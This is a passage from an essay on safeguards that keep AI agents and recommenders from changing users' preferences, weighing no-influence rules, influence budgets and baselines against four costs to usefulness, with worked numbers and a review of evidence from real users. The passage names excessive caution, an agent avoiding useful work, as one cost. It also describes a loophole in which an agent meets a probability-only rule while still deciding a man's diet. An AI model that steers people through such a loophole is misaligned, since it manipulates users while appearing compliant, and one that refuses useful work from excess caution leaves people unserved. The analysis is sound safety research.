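Designers could instead allow a small difference, as the influence budget in *Constructive Alignment* does. The proposal doesn't specify the size of the budget, the cap at each step or the baseline, so the loss of usefulness depends on those choices. It also suggests that requirements should grow with a system's influence. Simpler methods may be enough for a system whose effects are small and temporary, so the bill-paying assistant might not need most of this caution.

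The strict rule is severe, but it still allows steering because it compares only probabilities. Suppose a man has a 50% chance of becoming a vegetarian this year, and vegetables have a 50% chance of being cheap. The agent could make him a vegetarian whenever vegetables are cheap and keep him eating meat whenever they are not. His overall chance would still be 50%, so the agent would satisfy the rule even though it had decided whether he became a vegetarian.

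### Four costs and how they grow

The loss of usefulness has four parts, and different designs make different parts worse:

| Cost | Example | Where it is most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Stale service | A vegetarian's assistant keeps buying steak | A baseline fixed at the start |
| Forgone good influence | A tutor never sets the puzzles that would interest a pupil | Scores that ignore changes the agent causes |
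| Wrong predictions | The assistant expects the vegetarian to eat the steak | Path-specific objectives |
| Excess caution | An agent avoids useful work because it might slightly change someone | The strict no-influence rule |

A person loses more value as her preferences move further from the ones the agent serves. Suppose the reader whose interest in gossip rises by one point a week loses one unit of value each week for every point between her current interest and the agent's baseline. If the baseline is fixed at the start, she loses 1 + 2 + … + 52 = 1,378 units in the first year and 4,082 in the second. If the agent renews the baseline every week, she loses at most 52 units a year.

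If her tastes settle, her weekly loss stops growing, though the total keeps rising. If her interest stopped rising after twelve weeks, close to the three months that Stray and colleagues cite, she would lose 558 units under the fixed baseline in the first year and 624 in each later year.

Renewing the baseline doesn't recover the good influence a person has missed. Each time the tutor chooses a lesson, the calculation starts again from a pupil who finds mathematics dull and would continue to. Judged by the preferences she could have acquired, ten lessons of exam practice are worth 44 points less than the course with puzzles and number theory. Over twenty lessons, with the extra ones spent on number theory, the difference is 94. If nobody awakens her interest, she loses something in every later lesson, so the loss can keep growing even if her preferences never change. The gains in tutoring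 trials suggest that such losses could matter, although those trials mainly measured skill.

The agent's predictions get worse as its imagined user moves further from the real one. That gap can widen for years if the baseline is fixed. Renewing the baseline starts each calculation from the real person, so the errors are likely to be small when the agent is choosing tonight's dinner and larger when its plan runs for months.

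An agent can be too cautious even if nobody's preferences drift. The excess caution grows with the number of ways the agent can affect people and with how far ahead designers apply the rule. Booking a holiday may not change someone's tastes this week but may change them over the next five years. An agent that must avoid both short-term and long-term changes has fewer plans to choose from than one that must avoid only short-term changes.

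Designers can often reduce one of these drawbacks only by making another worse. The strict rule largely removes stale service by preventing the changes that cause it, but it also prevents the pupil from becoming interested in mathematics.

### Evidence from real users

Measurements of any of these losses with real users are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) gives some reasons why researchers use simulations instead of experiments on live platforms. Live experiments show how people really behave, but they have to fit the platforms' policies, often last only a short time and are hard to scale up. Simulations avoid those limits but depend on their assumptions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Short experiments are a particular problem because the effects of serving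 outdated preferences and forgoing good influence may take months or years to build up.

The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues lasted long enough to detect some of this, but its alternative feeds weren't designed to serve the preferences people would have had.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, even after it ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from what users did during the campaign. The study didn't test this safeguard, and engagement doesn't show whether users were better served. But the result suggests that a brief trial of the safeguard could give a misleading estimate of how much usefulness is lost, because the recommender would keep adapting to what users did during the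 trial after it ended.

A company could measure fairly directly how much usefulness a recommender loses by serving the preferences people would have had without it. The company could keep a random group of users on a default feed and use their behaviour to estimate what similar people would want without the recommender. For one day, it could use those estimates to choose posts for other users, then ask those users how the feed compared with their usual one. Repeating the test after six months and after a year would show whether the loss was growing. The estimates would describe groups, not individuals, so the test would miss some of the ways the recommender had changed particular people.

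The good influence that the safeguard prevents is harder to measure. The company would need a second group in which an agent deliberately tried to improve people's preferences, and someone would have to decide beforehand what counted as an improvement.
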